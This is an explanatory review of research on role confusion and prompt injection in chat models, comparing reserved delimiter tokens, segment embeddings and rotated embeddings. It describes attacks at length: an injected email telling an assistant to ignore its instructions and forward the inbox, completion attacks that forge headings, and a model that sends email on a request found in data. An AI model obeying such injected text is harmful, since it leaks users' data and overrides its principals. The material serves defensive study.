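# Role embeddings and reserved delimiter tokens as fixes for role confusion in language models

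## Message roles, role confusion and two explanations for it

A chat language model processes one long sequence of text from several sources. A developer writes standing instructions, a user types requests, the model adds replies, and software inserts the emails, web pages or search results that a task requires. Each labelled source is a role: system, user, assistant or tool (also called data). Models that write out their thinking before they answer also have a reasoning role. Some roles have more authority than others, but models often act on text from one role as if it had come from another, usually a more trusted one. Attackers exploit this failure, which is called role confusion.

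Engineers have tried to fix role confusion by marking the source of text more strongly. Reserved delimiter tokens mark where each message begins and ends, while role embeddings mark every token inside it. Whether these marks are the right fix depends on the cause. Models may confuse roles because the network has no built-in place for a role label, because the label rarely mattered in their training examples, or because each problem makes the other worse.

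### How text enters a model

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up a vector, the token's embedding, for each number. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, set the step out formally. The model stores a matrix $E$ with one row for each of the $V$ vocabulary entries and $D$ columns. The token $x_m$ at position $m$ receives the embedding

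$$e_m = E[x_m],$$

which is simply row $x_m$ of the matrix.

That formula's only input is the token's number, so if the same token appears at positions $m$ and $n$, then $e_m = e_n$, regardless of who wrote each passage. Suppose a system message tells an email assistant that it may forward messages, and a web page that the assistant opens also contains the word "forward". Both occurrences enter the network as the same vector, unless a difference such as a capital letter or a leading space changes the token. The model also receives position information. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, and Llama 2 builds position into its attention layers, but this information gives only the order of the tokens, not who wrote them.

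Attention layers then mix information between tokens, so the vector for "forward" soon depends on the text that precedes it. The vector can now reflect the token's role, but the network has to infer from the surrounding tokens that this particular "forward" belongs to a web page.

### The chat template

Programs usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template turns the list into the single sequence that the model continues. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens", with control tokens that show its structure. Formats differ even between chat models built on the same base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong format.

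Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents the template of Llama 3, a family of open models used in much of the research in this area. The table lists the template's pieces in order for a system message. The numbers come from Raschka's code for the closely related Llama 3.2, in *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py*.

| Piece of the sequence | Kind of token | Number in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
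| Marker that opens the whole prompt | reserved | 128000 |
| Marker that opens a header | reserved | 128006 |
| Role name: "system" | ordinary text | below 128000 |
| Marker that closes the header | reserved | 128007 |
| Two line breaks | ordinary text | below 128000 |
| The system message itself | ordinary text | below 128000 |
| Marker that ends the message | reserved | 128009 |

A user message repeats the pattern from the header onwards, with "user" as the role name. The prompt ends with an assistant header, and the model writes the reply after it. Meta's *Llama 3.1* adds a role called "ipython" for the output of tools, so an email that the assistant fetches appears under that header.

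The markers are reserved, so ordinary text is not allowed to produce them. Raschka's code inserts them by token number and encodes message content with no special tokens permitted. If an email's author types out the header marker, the tokenizer therefore produces a series of ordinary tokens instead of token 128006. An application that calls the tokenizer with other settings loses this protection. The role name between the markers is not protected, because the code encodes "system" or "user" as plain text, with tokens that any email can contain. The only explicit labels that distinguish a 2,000-word email from a user's request are a handful of tokens at the start and end of the email.

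### Privilege, prompt injection and how to count it

Roles matter because they are ranked by privilege, which determines whose instruction prevails in a conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper, put system messages at the top, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs at the bottom. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. Wallace and colleagues made an exception for text from browsing and tools, where they treated every instruction as one to ignore. Deployed systems can need a finer ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts five tiers of stakeholders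 in OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models.

Wallace and colleagues describe a hypothetical email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The user asks it to read the latest email, which proposes a meeting at ten and then tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the whole inbox to the sender. The email is a data segment, which is text the model should process but not obey. The order inside it is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in text that should carry no authority, so that the model will follow it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give a milder example with real model output in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They asked Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, to summarise some emails, and the system prompt forbade it to act on requests inside them. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked its reader to send back a confirmation.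 The email was not an attack, but the model still called the function that sends email.

Researchers call an injection indirect when it arrives in third-party material and direct when the user types it. Instructions from the user count as an injection when the developer wants user text treated purely as data, as in a translation service, or when the user tries to override the system message.

The usual score for such tests is the attack success rate, the share of injections that the model follows. Robust accuracy is one minus that share. If a model follows the injections in 30 of 100 emails, its attack success rate is 30% and its robust accuracy is 70%. Wu and colleagues measure robust accuracy by inserting orders to print the word "hacked" and counting the outputs that do not contain it. A model that ignored every email would have a robust accuracy of 100%, so careful studies also report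 a measure of usefulness.

High robust accuracy also doesn't show how a model resisted the attacks. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) distinguish role perception, where the model recognises that text came from a tool and ignores any commands in it, from attack memorisation, where the model recognises a familiar kind of malicious request. Only role perception should protect against previously unseen attacks. Failures are also ambiguous, since a model that obeys a command in an email may have mistaken it for the user's words, or may have identified its source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues argue for mistaken perception because they found that writing style has more influence than role tags inside the models they examined.

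### The architectural explanation

Wu and colleagues attribute role confusion to the lookup described above. The embeddings encode meaning and position encodes order, but neither encodes a message's rank, so a user prompt which announces that the system prompt is outdated can override it through wording alone. They acknowledge that delimiter tokens supply some of the missing information, but only a few tokens then carry the role, so the signal probably fades over a long input such as a novel. Attackers may also learn the delimiters and forge them. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) argue that the network should have, from its first layer onward, an explicit representation of which tokens are executable. An ordinary model must infer this from context, and in an injection the attacker has written part of that context.

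Much of this view's appeal comes from the history of computer security. Databases once suffered from SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command, and processors once executed whatever an intruder managed to write into memory. As Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues point out, engineers responded with techniques that keep commands and data apart, including a way to mark regions of memory as not executable. Engineers did this instead of trying to teach the processor to recognise suspicious data.

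Attention layers weigh tokens differently according to context, including the headers, so they do not literally treat all tokens alike. Wu and colleagues write that the layers process all tokens "equally", but they put the word in quotation marks. The more defensible claim is that the tokens themselves carry no mark of their role, so the network must infer it from context, which an attacker can influence.

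### The missing-data explanation

In ordinary chat training with the same template, the correct reply complies with a request whether it comes from the system message or the user. If the correct reply hardly ever depends on the role label, training doesn't teach the network to use the header, however clearly it is written. Even Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, who stress the architecture, attribute the lack of separation partly to the fact that chat models were developed as instruction followers, for which instructions can occur anywhere in the input.

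Wallace and colleagues tried the remedy this suggests. They kept the architecture of GPT-3.5 Turbo and added training examples in which the ranking mattered. For compatible requests, they split a task such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts in different roles, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting requests, they mostly trained it to answer as though it had never read the lower-ranked instruction. Robustness rose by up to 63% over a model fine-tuned in a similar way without these examples, and by up to 34% on attacks that the team had kept out of training, including injections through tools other than a browser. The gains on these unseen attacks suggest that the existing architecture may be sufficient. Wallace and colleagues do not claim this, and they list specialised embeddings for different message levels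 as future work.

The result can be interpreted another way. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data similar to that of Wallace and colleagues, then inserted a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints in either the user message or the system message. The fine-tuned model refused the forbidden request 99.8% of the time with the sentence in the user message and 99.2% with it in the system message. Before this fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. The new examples had apparently taught the model to distrust a phrase wherever it occurred, and made it less sensitive to role. The test used only 50 prompts, with ten responses to each, and it isn't obvious what a model should do with a system message that cancels its own rules. Still, the result casts doubt on treating better scores as proof that a model tracks roles.

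### The intermediate view

In principle, a token's role is easy to compute, because it is the role named in the last genuine header before the token. Training may fail to teach this rule because other rules are easier to learn and fit the examples nearly as well. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and support it with a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either an instruction or material to work on, and then tested it with attacks. The model did much better against the attacks, but its answers hardly changed when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checking, whichever message they appeared in.

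Adding swapped examples raised robust accuracy against one set of prompt-extraction attacks from 33% to 96%. The model then turned out to be using another shortcut, treating whatever came nearest the start of the input as the privileged instruction. On one type of attack, putting a little general text before the real instruction cut its performance from 100% to below 50%. More examples reduced that problem too. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of patching has no natural end, because delimiters are a weak signal that pretraining text rarely contains, whereas pretrained models are already very good at picking out the first tokens of an input. A defender of the missing-data explanation could reply that examples did repair each fault once someone had found it. The intermediate view adds that an explicit mark on every token makes the correct rule easier to find, so training needs fewer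 and less varied examples.

### What each explanation predicts

Two kinds of fine-tuning examples matter for the test: clean examples, which contain no injected instructions, and adversarial examples, which pair injected instructions with a correct response that ignores them.

| Explanation | Same examples, role marks added to the network | Same network, adversarial examples added |
|---|---|---|
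| Architectural | Large gain, even from clean examples alone | Gain on attacks that resemble the training examples, weak transfer to new ones |
| Missing-data | Little gain, since the examples still give no reason to use the mark | Large gain that transfers to new attacks, with or without marks |
| Intermediate | Gain that is largest when examples are few or narrow, and shrinks as they grow in number and variety | Gain with or without marks, but the unmarked network needs more examples and picks up more shortcuts |

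Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues ran the comparison in the middle column, using the same clean examples for every architecture, and Wallace and colleagues ran the comparison in the right column. Wu and colleagues crossed the two, training models with and without role embeddings on clean and adversarial examples separately. The crossed design is more informative because it shows whether the gain from role marks changes in size with the training examples. Only such a change can distinguish the architectural explanation from the intermediate view, since a gain on a single training set fits both.

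No experiment isolates the architecture completely, either. A pretrained network has to be fine-tuned before it can use a new role marker, and even clean examples teach it that tasks come under one marker and material under another. The missing-data explanation is hard to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a failure to examples that nobody wrote.

The evidence includes training comparisons, measurements inside models, observations of released models, and attacks by people who know exactly which defence they face. Some of the measurements inside models use role probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict which role it assigns to a token.

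## Theory: what each design adds to the model's input

A standard model looks up the same vector for the word "forward" in an email as in a user's request. Reserved delimiters leave that vector unchanged and mark the start of the email with a token its author could not have typed. A segment embedding adds a second vector, meaning "data", to the vector for "forward". A rotated embedding turns the vector for "forward" to point in a new direction. All three designs indicate that a third party wrote the word, but they differ in where they put that information and how much processing the network must do to use it.

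### Reserved delimiters

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, started from the format of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. In that format, three hash signs and the word "instruction" introduce the task, and three hash signs and "input" introduce the material to work on. These markers are ordinary text, so an attacker can type them. An email might end with a fake "response" heading and answer, followed by a fake "instruction" heading and a new order. The model then tends to treat the original task as finished and start on the new one. Chen and colleagues call this a completion attack.

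Chen and colleagues replaced the headings with five new vocabulary entries, one each for the hash signs, the colon, and the words "instruction", "input" and "response". Every new entry needs a row in the embedding matrix $E$, which comes to 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers in Llama-7B, one of the two models they used. They found that fine-tuning could not teach the model a new token from scratch, so they started each new row as a copy of the row for its ordinary counterpart. The reserved "instruction" token, for example, started with the row for the ordinary word "instruction". A genuine marker and a typed imitation therefore enter the network as identical vectors when fine-tuning begins, and only training moves them apart.

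New entries are no use if ordinary text can produce them. The StruQ markers have a written form that the tokenizer converts into the reserved number, so a program in front of the model deletes those written forms from the data. It repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing, because an attacker can split one marker around another so that deleting the inner copy joins the outer halves into a working marker. The program also deletes every pair of ordinary hash signs, because Chen and colleagues found that imitations built from two hash signs still had some success. A minor drawback is that a document that uses hash signs for its section headings loses most of those signs.

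The tokenizer rule for Llama 3 also makes the reserved token impossible to forge, but it deletes nothing, so the model still receives the characters of a typed marker and may recognise what they imitate. Neither method can stop an attacker from writing something that resembles a marker. Chen and colleagues tried headings with different capitalisation, missing spaces, single-letter typos and near-synonyms. No filter could list every such variant, so the model has to learn to resist them in training.

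### Segment embeddings

In ISE, Wu and colleagues give the model a second lookup table, $S$, with one row for each of $H$ roles and the same $D$ columns as the token table. The software that assembles the input supplies a role number $h_m$ with every token: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. The vector that enters the network is

$$z_m = E[x_m] + S[h_m].$$

The role embedding table contains $H \times D$ numbers, where $H$ is the number of roles and $D$ is the length of the model's embedding vectors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, $D$ is 4,096, so four roles add 16,384 parameters, or about 0.0002% of the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the new parameters together with all the other weights. Every token in a role receives the same shift, so the distance between "forward" and "send" is the same inside an email as inside a user's request.

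The idea is older than chat models. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, added one of two vectors to each token to show which of two sentences it came from, because it was trained partly to judge whether the second sentence really followed the first. Some 2019 dialogue models used similar vectors to show which speaker produced each token. Wu and colleagues took the idea from BERT and added a role for the model's own output. A chat model feeds each token it writes back into its input, so those tokens need a label too. Earlier replies can also contain requests, such as for more details.

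A little algebra shows what the extra vector makes possible. An attention layer decides how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ by multiplying their vectors by two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and taking the dot product of the results. Write $e$ for a token's ordinary vector and $r$ for its role vector, and leave aside position and rescaling. The score in the first layer is then

$$W_Q(e_i + r_i)\cdot W_K(e_j + r_j) = W_Q e_i\cdot W_K e_j + W_Q e_i\cdot W_K r_j + W_Q r_i\cdot W_K e_j + W_Q r_i\cdot W_K r_j.$$

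The last term depends only on the two roles. Training could make it strongly negative when $i$ belongs to the model's reply and $j$ belongs to an email, so that the reply would draw less on the email regardless of the email's wording. A standard model has only the term $W_Q e_i\cdot W_K e_j$ in its first layer. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) treats the lack of a role term as the basic flaw in standard attention and adds one explicitly in every layer. ISE gets a version of this term in the first layer because it adds role embeddings to the token embeddings.

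### Rotated embeddings

The most direct way to separate instructions from data would be to give every vocabulary entry two vectors, one for each use. For Llama 3, with about 128,000 entries, the second table would contain roughly 524 million numbers. In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues reject this option partly for its size and partly because training the table would take a large amount of text with a role label on every token, which web pages do not have. They calculate the data vector from the instruction vector instead. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For data tokens, the model splits the vector into pairs of numbers and gives each pair a quarter turn:

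$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a).$$

The operation swaps neighbours and changes some signs, so it adds no parameters. Here is how the two kinds of mark change a token whose vector has only four numbers, with (0.5, 0, 0.5, −1) as the role vector:

| Treatment | Resulting vector | Length | Angle to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, −2, 4) | 5.48 | 0° |
| Role vector added | (3.5, 1, −1.5, 3) | 4.95 | about 12° |
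| Rotated | (−1, 3, −4, −2) | 5.48 | 90° |

The original and rotated vectors are at right angles because their dot product is −3 + 3 + 8 − 8 = 0. This rotation turns every vector by 90°, whereas the 12° depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and training could change it by making the role vector longer or shorter.

This matters because models such as Llama rescale every vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. If the token's vector were twice as long, the same role vector would turn it by only about 6°, and rescaling would not change that angle. Zhang and colleagues warn that token vectors can grow during fine-tuning and dilute the role vector in this way, so their design multiplies the role vector by a number that the model can learn to increase. A rotated vector needs no such correction, because its angle to the original doesn't depend on its length.

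Rotation also disrupts a pretrained model much more than adding a small vector does. If $R$ is the rotation, the first layer computes $W_K R e$ for a data token instead of $W_K e$, which is equivalent to replacing the matrix $W_K$ with $W_K R$ for data tokens only. The model was not pretrained with $W_K R$, so it has to relearn how to process every word that appears as data, whereas adding a small vector preserves most of what it learned in pretraining.

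ASIDE distinguishes only two roles, although Zverev and colleagues note that further rotations could represent more. It keeps the reserved delimiters, as ISE does when Wu and colleagues apply it to Llama 3, so the relevant comparison is usually between delimiters alone and delimiters with a mark on every token.

### Delimiters already determine the role

If the filter or tokenizer rule works perfectly, a token's role is the one named in the latest genuine header before it, and an extra label adds no information. For example, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which builds on ISE, takes each token's role number straight from the chat template, so a simple program could calculate the same numbers from the delimiters.

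A transformer can do the same calculation. With the StruQ markers, one attention layer is enough in principle. Each token attends to the most recent of the three reserved words for "instruction", "input" and "response", and copies a signal that identifies it. Llama 3's template needs a second layer because its role names are ordinary text. In one layer, the marker that closes the header copies the role name just before it. In the next, each token of the message attends to the latest closing marker and copies the role from there. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so this uses few of them.

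Where delimiters are reliable, a standard network can therefore represent who wrote a token, so the strong version of the architectural explanation, which says it cannot, is wrong. A weaker version could still be true, in which the network can calculate the role but training may not find the calculation, or the calculation breaks down under attack.

The weaker version is plausible for two reasons. First, with delimiters, the role arrives late, so the first layer or two must process "forward" in an email before the information that it is data is available. A segment embedding or rotation supplies the role before any processing starts. Second, attention compares vectors by dot product, regardless of whether a token has the reserved number, so text whose vectors are close to those of a genuine header can draw some of the attention meant for the header. This risk is greatest early in StruQ's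 fine-tuning, when the markers' embeddings are still copies of those of ordinary tokens. With a segment embedding or rotation, the software assigns the role number, and no wording in an email can change it.

A model can still confuse roles when every token is marked correctly. For example, an email can resemble a user's request so closely that the later layers receive conflicting signals from the mark and the text's style. Which signal prevails depends on the weights the model learned from its training examples.

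### Does the signal fade over long text?

Wu and colleagues claim that the effect of delimiters weakens over an input as long as a novel. They do not derive this, but the arithmetic of attention shows how it could happen.

Attention converts scores into shares that sum to one. Suppose a token is looking for its header, the header's score is higher than every other token's by a margin $\Delta$, and there are $n$ other tokens with equal scores. The header's share of the attention is

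$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n},$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a margin of 7, the header receives 92% of the attention among 100 other tokens, 35% among 2,000 and 1% among 100,000. The header hasn't changed, but the competition has grown. A token with its own role vector has no need to find a header at all, so its mark does not weaken in this way.

The same formula shows that fading is avoidable. The header keeps half of the attention when $\Delta$ equals the natural logarithm of $n$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 7.6 for 2,000 and 11.5 for 100,000. The required margin grows slowly with input length, so a network trained on long inputs might well learn it. Later layers can also amplify a weak signal if nothing else interferes with it.

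Researchers usually fine-tune these defences on short texts, such as the Alpaca examples that Chen and colleagues used, and a short text never requires a large margin. If a model starts confusing roles halfway through a novel, the cause may be the lack of long training examples as much as the design of the network. A fair test of the two explanations would have to train both kinds of model on long inputs.

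Even with every token marked, a two-line system message still competes for attention with thousands of tokens from the novel when the model writes its reply. The marks make it possible for the network to favour the system message, but it must still learn to do so.

### How training could cancel the marks

An explicit mark helps only if the model keeps using it. Designers normally add marks to a model that was pretrained without them, so at first the marks make its predictions worse. Training may reduce this error fastest by canceling the marks' effect, which would restore the old model and its role confusion. Clean examples may do little to prevent this, since a model can often answer them correctly without knowing each token's role. Adversarial examples encourage the model to keep using the marks, because the right answer depends on them.

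Training can easily remove the effect of an added role vector. The role table is trainable, so training can shrink all its rows towards zero or make them nearly equal. Training can also make the first layer's matrices map the differences between role vectors to zero. With two roles, there is only one such difference, so a matrix that maps it to zero loses one direction out of 4,096 and keeps everything else about the token.

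A rotation is harder to remove, at least for a single matrix. Suppose a matrix $A$ gives the same result for a token whether or not the token has been rotated. Then $Ae = ARe$ for every vector $e$, which means that

$$A(R - I) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. For a quarter turn, $R - I$ has an inverse, so the only solution is $A = 0$. In other words, no matrix can ignore this rotation for every possible vector unless it ignores the token as well.

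However, Zverev and colleagues chose rotation partly because of evidence that real token vectors lie mostly in a smaller part of the space, which would leave room for the rotated copies elsewhere. If the original and rotated vectors occupied completely separate subspaces, one matrix could leave the originals unchanged and rotate the copies back, so the separation that makes the role easy to detect would also make it easy to erase. Nonlinear layers could also learn to detect data tokens and reverse the rotation.

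Zverev and colleagues raised the concern that a network might learn to cancel the rotation their design applies, but when they compared trained models, they found that its effect persisted into the later layers. Whether a network cancels such marks depends partly on geometry and partly on whether keeping them helps it fit its training examples, as the intermediate view would predict.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

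Some researchers make a stronger argument for architectural change, claiming that standard models can never separate instructions from data reliably. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start with an observer who sees one vector from inside the model and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

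$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce vectors with the same frequencies and 1 if they never produce the same vector. Ordinary vocabulary overlaps heavily. With the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, Pant and colleagues found that about 66% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in a collection of user messages. The vector for "forward" alone therefore can't reveal its source with certainty.

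Nobody expects a model to judge a token in isolation, so the result depends on what happens once context is available. Pant and colleagues dismiss delimiters as forgeable because they belong to the same vocabulary as ordinary text, so an attacker can include them in a message. That is true of an application that neither filters its input nor restricts its tokenizer, but false of StruQ. Pant and colleagues also assume that the vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap deeper inside the network, where they already include some context. Their evidence is that system prompts and user messages produced only partly distinct vectors in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B that they checked. But the prompts and messages also differed in subject and style, so the comparison shows little about how well the model tracks roles.

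Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE from their theorem, arguing that an attacker cannot forge its rotation. This seems too generous. They require an exempt design to have a tag that survives every layer and that attention cannot modify, but ASIDE rotates the vectors only once, and later layers can alter them. The theorem also relies on the fact that no finite set of training examples covers every way of phrasing an attack. This applies to ASIDE too, because although the rotation shows who wrote each token, data tokens still influence the reply, and only training discourages the model from obeying them.

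*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a narrower and more useful theorem. If a system receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream and uses content alone to decide which parts are commands, some text will have a nonzero probability of fooling it. The theorem does not apply if a trusted component outside the model verifies where each piece of text came from, which is the job of both the delimiter filter and the software that assigns role numbers.

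Both theorems concern perfect guarantees. Neither a defence that fails once in a million attempts nor one that fails half the time meets that standard, so the theorems can't predict which design will fail less often.

### Who assigns the labels

All of these designs rely on ordinary software that tracks where each piece of text came from. In ASIDE, whoever deploys the model passes it a list of text chunks, each labeled "instruction" or "data". An email service would label the user's request as an instruction and every email in the inbox as data. The software tokenizes the chunks, joins them and builds a parallel list with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token. An attacker can choose the words of an email but cannot write to the parallel list.

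Chen and colleagues compare prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, where a 2,600 Hz tone on the voice line signalled that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and callers used it to make free calls. Engineers eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The parallel list in ISE or ASIDE is similarly a separate channel, while a reserved delimiter is more like a tone that stays on the voice line, with a filter to keep callers from producing it.

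Zhang and colleagues use separate labels for the operator's instructions, the model's earlier output, the user's input and external content. They point out that the application doesn't have to judge what a text means, because it already knows the source. This works for an email client or a search tool, but is harder in a chat window, where a user may type "summarise this" and paste a long email underneath in the same message. Labelling the whole message as user text gives an injection in the email the user's authority, while labelling it all as data removes that authority from the request to summarise. The software has no record of where the request ends and the email begins. Zverev and colleagues restrict ASIDE to cases where the roles are known in advance and leave general chatbots to future work.

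Wu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they prepared their training examples. UltraChat, one of their sources, stores each prompt as a single text. One prompt was a question about skydiving certificates, followed by a passage to base the answer on. They had GPT-4o split 10,000 of these prompts into system, user and data parts, and left about 190,000 others undivided. An occasional error in splitting does little harm in training examples of this kind.

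It would be far more serious in a live system. The splitter would have to read the attacker's text to decide which parts were data, and an email could contain a sentence that looked like the end of the quoted material and the start of a new request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* rules out a guarantee when roles are decided from content, as they would be here. The splitter would be open to the same role confusion it was supposed to prevent. A separate box for pasted material would avoid the problem, as long as people used it.

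Labels based on source don't suit some requests. A user might ask an assistant to carry out the steps in an installation guide on an external website. Zhang and colleagues aim for external text to have no instruction-level influence on the output. Taken literally, that goal would forbid the assistant from following the guide. The label shows who wrote the guide, but not whether the user has authorised the model to follow it.

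The label on a piece of text can also change during a conversation. If a model quotes an injected instruction while summarising an email, the quoted words become part of the model's output, so on the next turn they have a more trusted label than the email had. A real assistant using ISE or ASIDE would have to handle this, but the experiments on both methods covered only single exchanges.

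## Training comparisons: delimiter tokens and segment embeddings

StruQ combines reserved delimiters with adversarial examples, and Chen and colleagues only partly separated the effects of the two. When Wu and colleagues tested ISE, they trained models on StruQ's examples both with and without the injections, so their experiment includes reserved delimiters with only clean examples, a case missing from StruQ.

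### How StruQ teaches a model to ignore injections

Before StruQ, OpenAI's ChatML format used a special token to mark the start of each message. BIPIA, a defence developed by another team at about the same time as StruQ, also combined special delimiters with training on attacks. StruQ added the filter that stops attackers from producing the tokens, and an efficient way to make adversarial examples.

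They started from the cleaned Alpaca collection of about 52,000 tasks, of which about 32,600 include a data segment. They added an injected instruction to roughly half of the tasks with data and left the correct reply unchanged. Wu and colleagues built their adversarial set in the same way. In one of their examples, the user asks for a more concise version of a short text about the four members of Metallica. The adversarial version adds a sentence to the end of the text asking for a film summary, but the correct reply is still the shortened text about the band. Another version puts a fake heading and a fake answer before that request, as in a completion attack.

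The injected request is an ordinary Alpaca task, so the model can't identify it by its wording and has to consider where it appears. BIPIA drew its injections from a different source than its genuine instructions, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its model partly learned to recognise that source. When injections began with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", the BIPIA model followed 5% of them on its own test set but 54% on StruQ's. BIPIA also used a different base model, no filter and no clean examples, so the choice of injections may not be the main reason for this result.

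To test StruQ, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B and ended the data in 208 tasks with an instruction to print "Hacked!". A completion attack that copied the genuine headings succeeded 96% of the time against a Llama model without the defence, but never against StruQ. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ on either model, although attacks optimised by a program succeeded much more often. The defence had little effect on usefulness. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older model, the win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

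### Separating StruQ's tokens from its examples

Chen and colleagues call ordinary instruction tuning "a core contributor" to prompt injection because it teaches a model to follow instructions anywhere in its input. Two of their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a system) support this.

In one comparison, StruQ went back to ordinary text headings, switched off the filter and varied only the training examples. The most successful of six attacks worked 41% of the time on a model trained on clean examples, and 0% on one trained on StruQ's mixture of injections. The training examples alone were therefore enough to stop these six attacks. However, none of the six copied the genuine headings, and copied headings are the problem that reserved tokens should solve.

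In the other ablation, Chen and colleagues kept the adversarial examples and the filter, and compared text headings with reserved ones against attacks that copied or closely imitated the headings. The strongest attack succeeded 1% of the time with either kind, although they credit the reserved tokens with defeating near-copies of the headings. The win rate was 66.0% with text headings and 67.6% with reserved ones, a difference that could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

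They also tried to teach the model directly to tell genuine headings from fake ones. They replaced the genuine headings in some training examples with fake ones and trained the model to reply that the delimiters were invalid. The best attack's success rate rose from 41% to 70%, and the quality of the answers fell. Apparently the model learned to reject a prompt whose own headings were wrong, but did not generalize this to fake headings inside the data of a correctly formatted prompt.

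When Chen and colleagues put quotation marks around the data at test time, without any training, the completion attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 85%. This result doesn't show what reserved delimiters would do in a model fine-tuned to read them using only clean examples.

### Crossing the marks with the examples

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the clean Alpaca tasks and, separately, on the adversarial version. On each dataset, they compared text headings, reserved delimiters and ISE. Their main table labels the ISE models "+ISE", but an appendix shows that these models also had reserved delimiters. Because all Alpaca tasks share one system message, the researchers gave system and user text the same role vector.

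The tests used four attacks that tried to make the model print "hacked": the order alone, the order after a command to ignore previous instructions, the order after many line breaks or tabs, and a completion attack. In-domain attacks put the order at the end of the data, as the adversarial training examples do. Out-of-domain attacks use the same wording but put the order at both the beginning and the end, so "out-of-domain" refers only to position. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent.

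| Training examples | Attacks | Text headings | Reserved delimiters | Reserved delimiters and ISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | In-domain | 50.84 | 50.60 | 66.35 |
| Clean | Out-of-domain | 47.12 | 50.72 | 61.06 |
| Adversarial | In-domain | 92.31 | 99.16 | 99.76 |
| Adversarial | Out-of-domain | 80.53 | 82.93 | 90.26 |

Adversarial examples have by far the largest effect. They add between 29 and 49 points, depending on the marks and the type of attack. On clean examples, ISE adds 15.8 points over reserved delimiters in-domain and 10.3 out-of-domain. On adversarial examples, it adds 0.6 and 7.3. (Two of the gains that Wu and colleagues print do not match their own scores. They give the out-of-domain gain as 7.67 instead of 7.33, and ISE's gain against the in-domain completion attack on clean examples as 32.17 instead of 33.17.)

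Reserved delimiters by themselves lower the in-domain score by only 0.2 points on clean examples. On adversarial examples they raise it by 6.9 points, all from the completion attack, where robust accuracy rises from 70% to 100%. The missing-data explanation predicts this result. Clean examples never include a fake heading, so they give the model no training signal for telling fake headings from real ones. Adversarial examples provide that signal, and the reserved tokens make the difference easy to detect.

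This gain of 30 points against the completion attack conflicts with StruQ's ablation, in which text headings did as well as reserved ones. StruQ's filter deletes pairs of hash signs, which would explain part of the difference if Wu and colleagues tested without the filter. But imitation headings with a single hash sign, which the filter does not delete, also succeeded against their text-heading model 35% of the time. The base models also differed, and neither team tested which difference matters.

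### How certain the differences are

Each of these attacks used 208 tasks. For a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{208}} \approx 0.035,$$

or about 3.5 points. For the difference between two models it is at most about 5 points, and probably less, because both models face the same tasks. Averaging over four attacks reduces it further. ISE's gains of 16, 10 and 7 points are therefore probably not due to the choice of tasks, but gaps of two or three points could easily be.

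A larger unknown is how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training. Fine-tuning involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, and Wu and colleagues report one score per model, with no spread across training runs.

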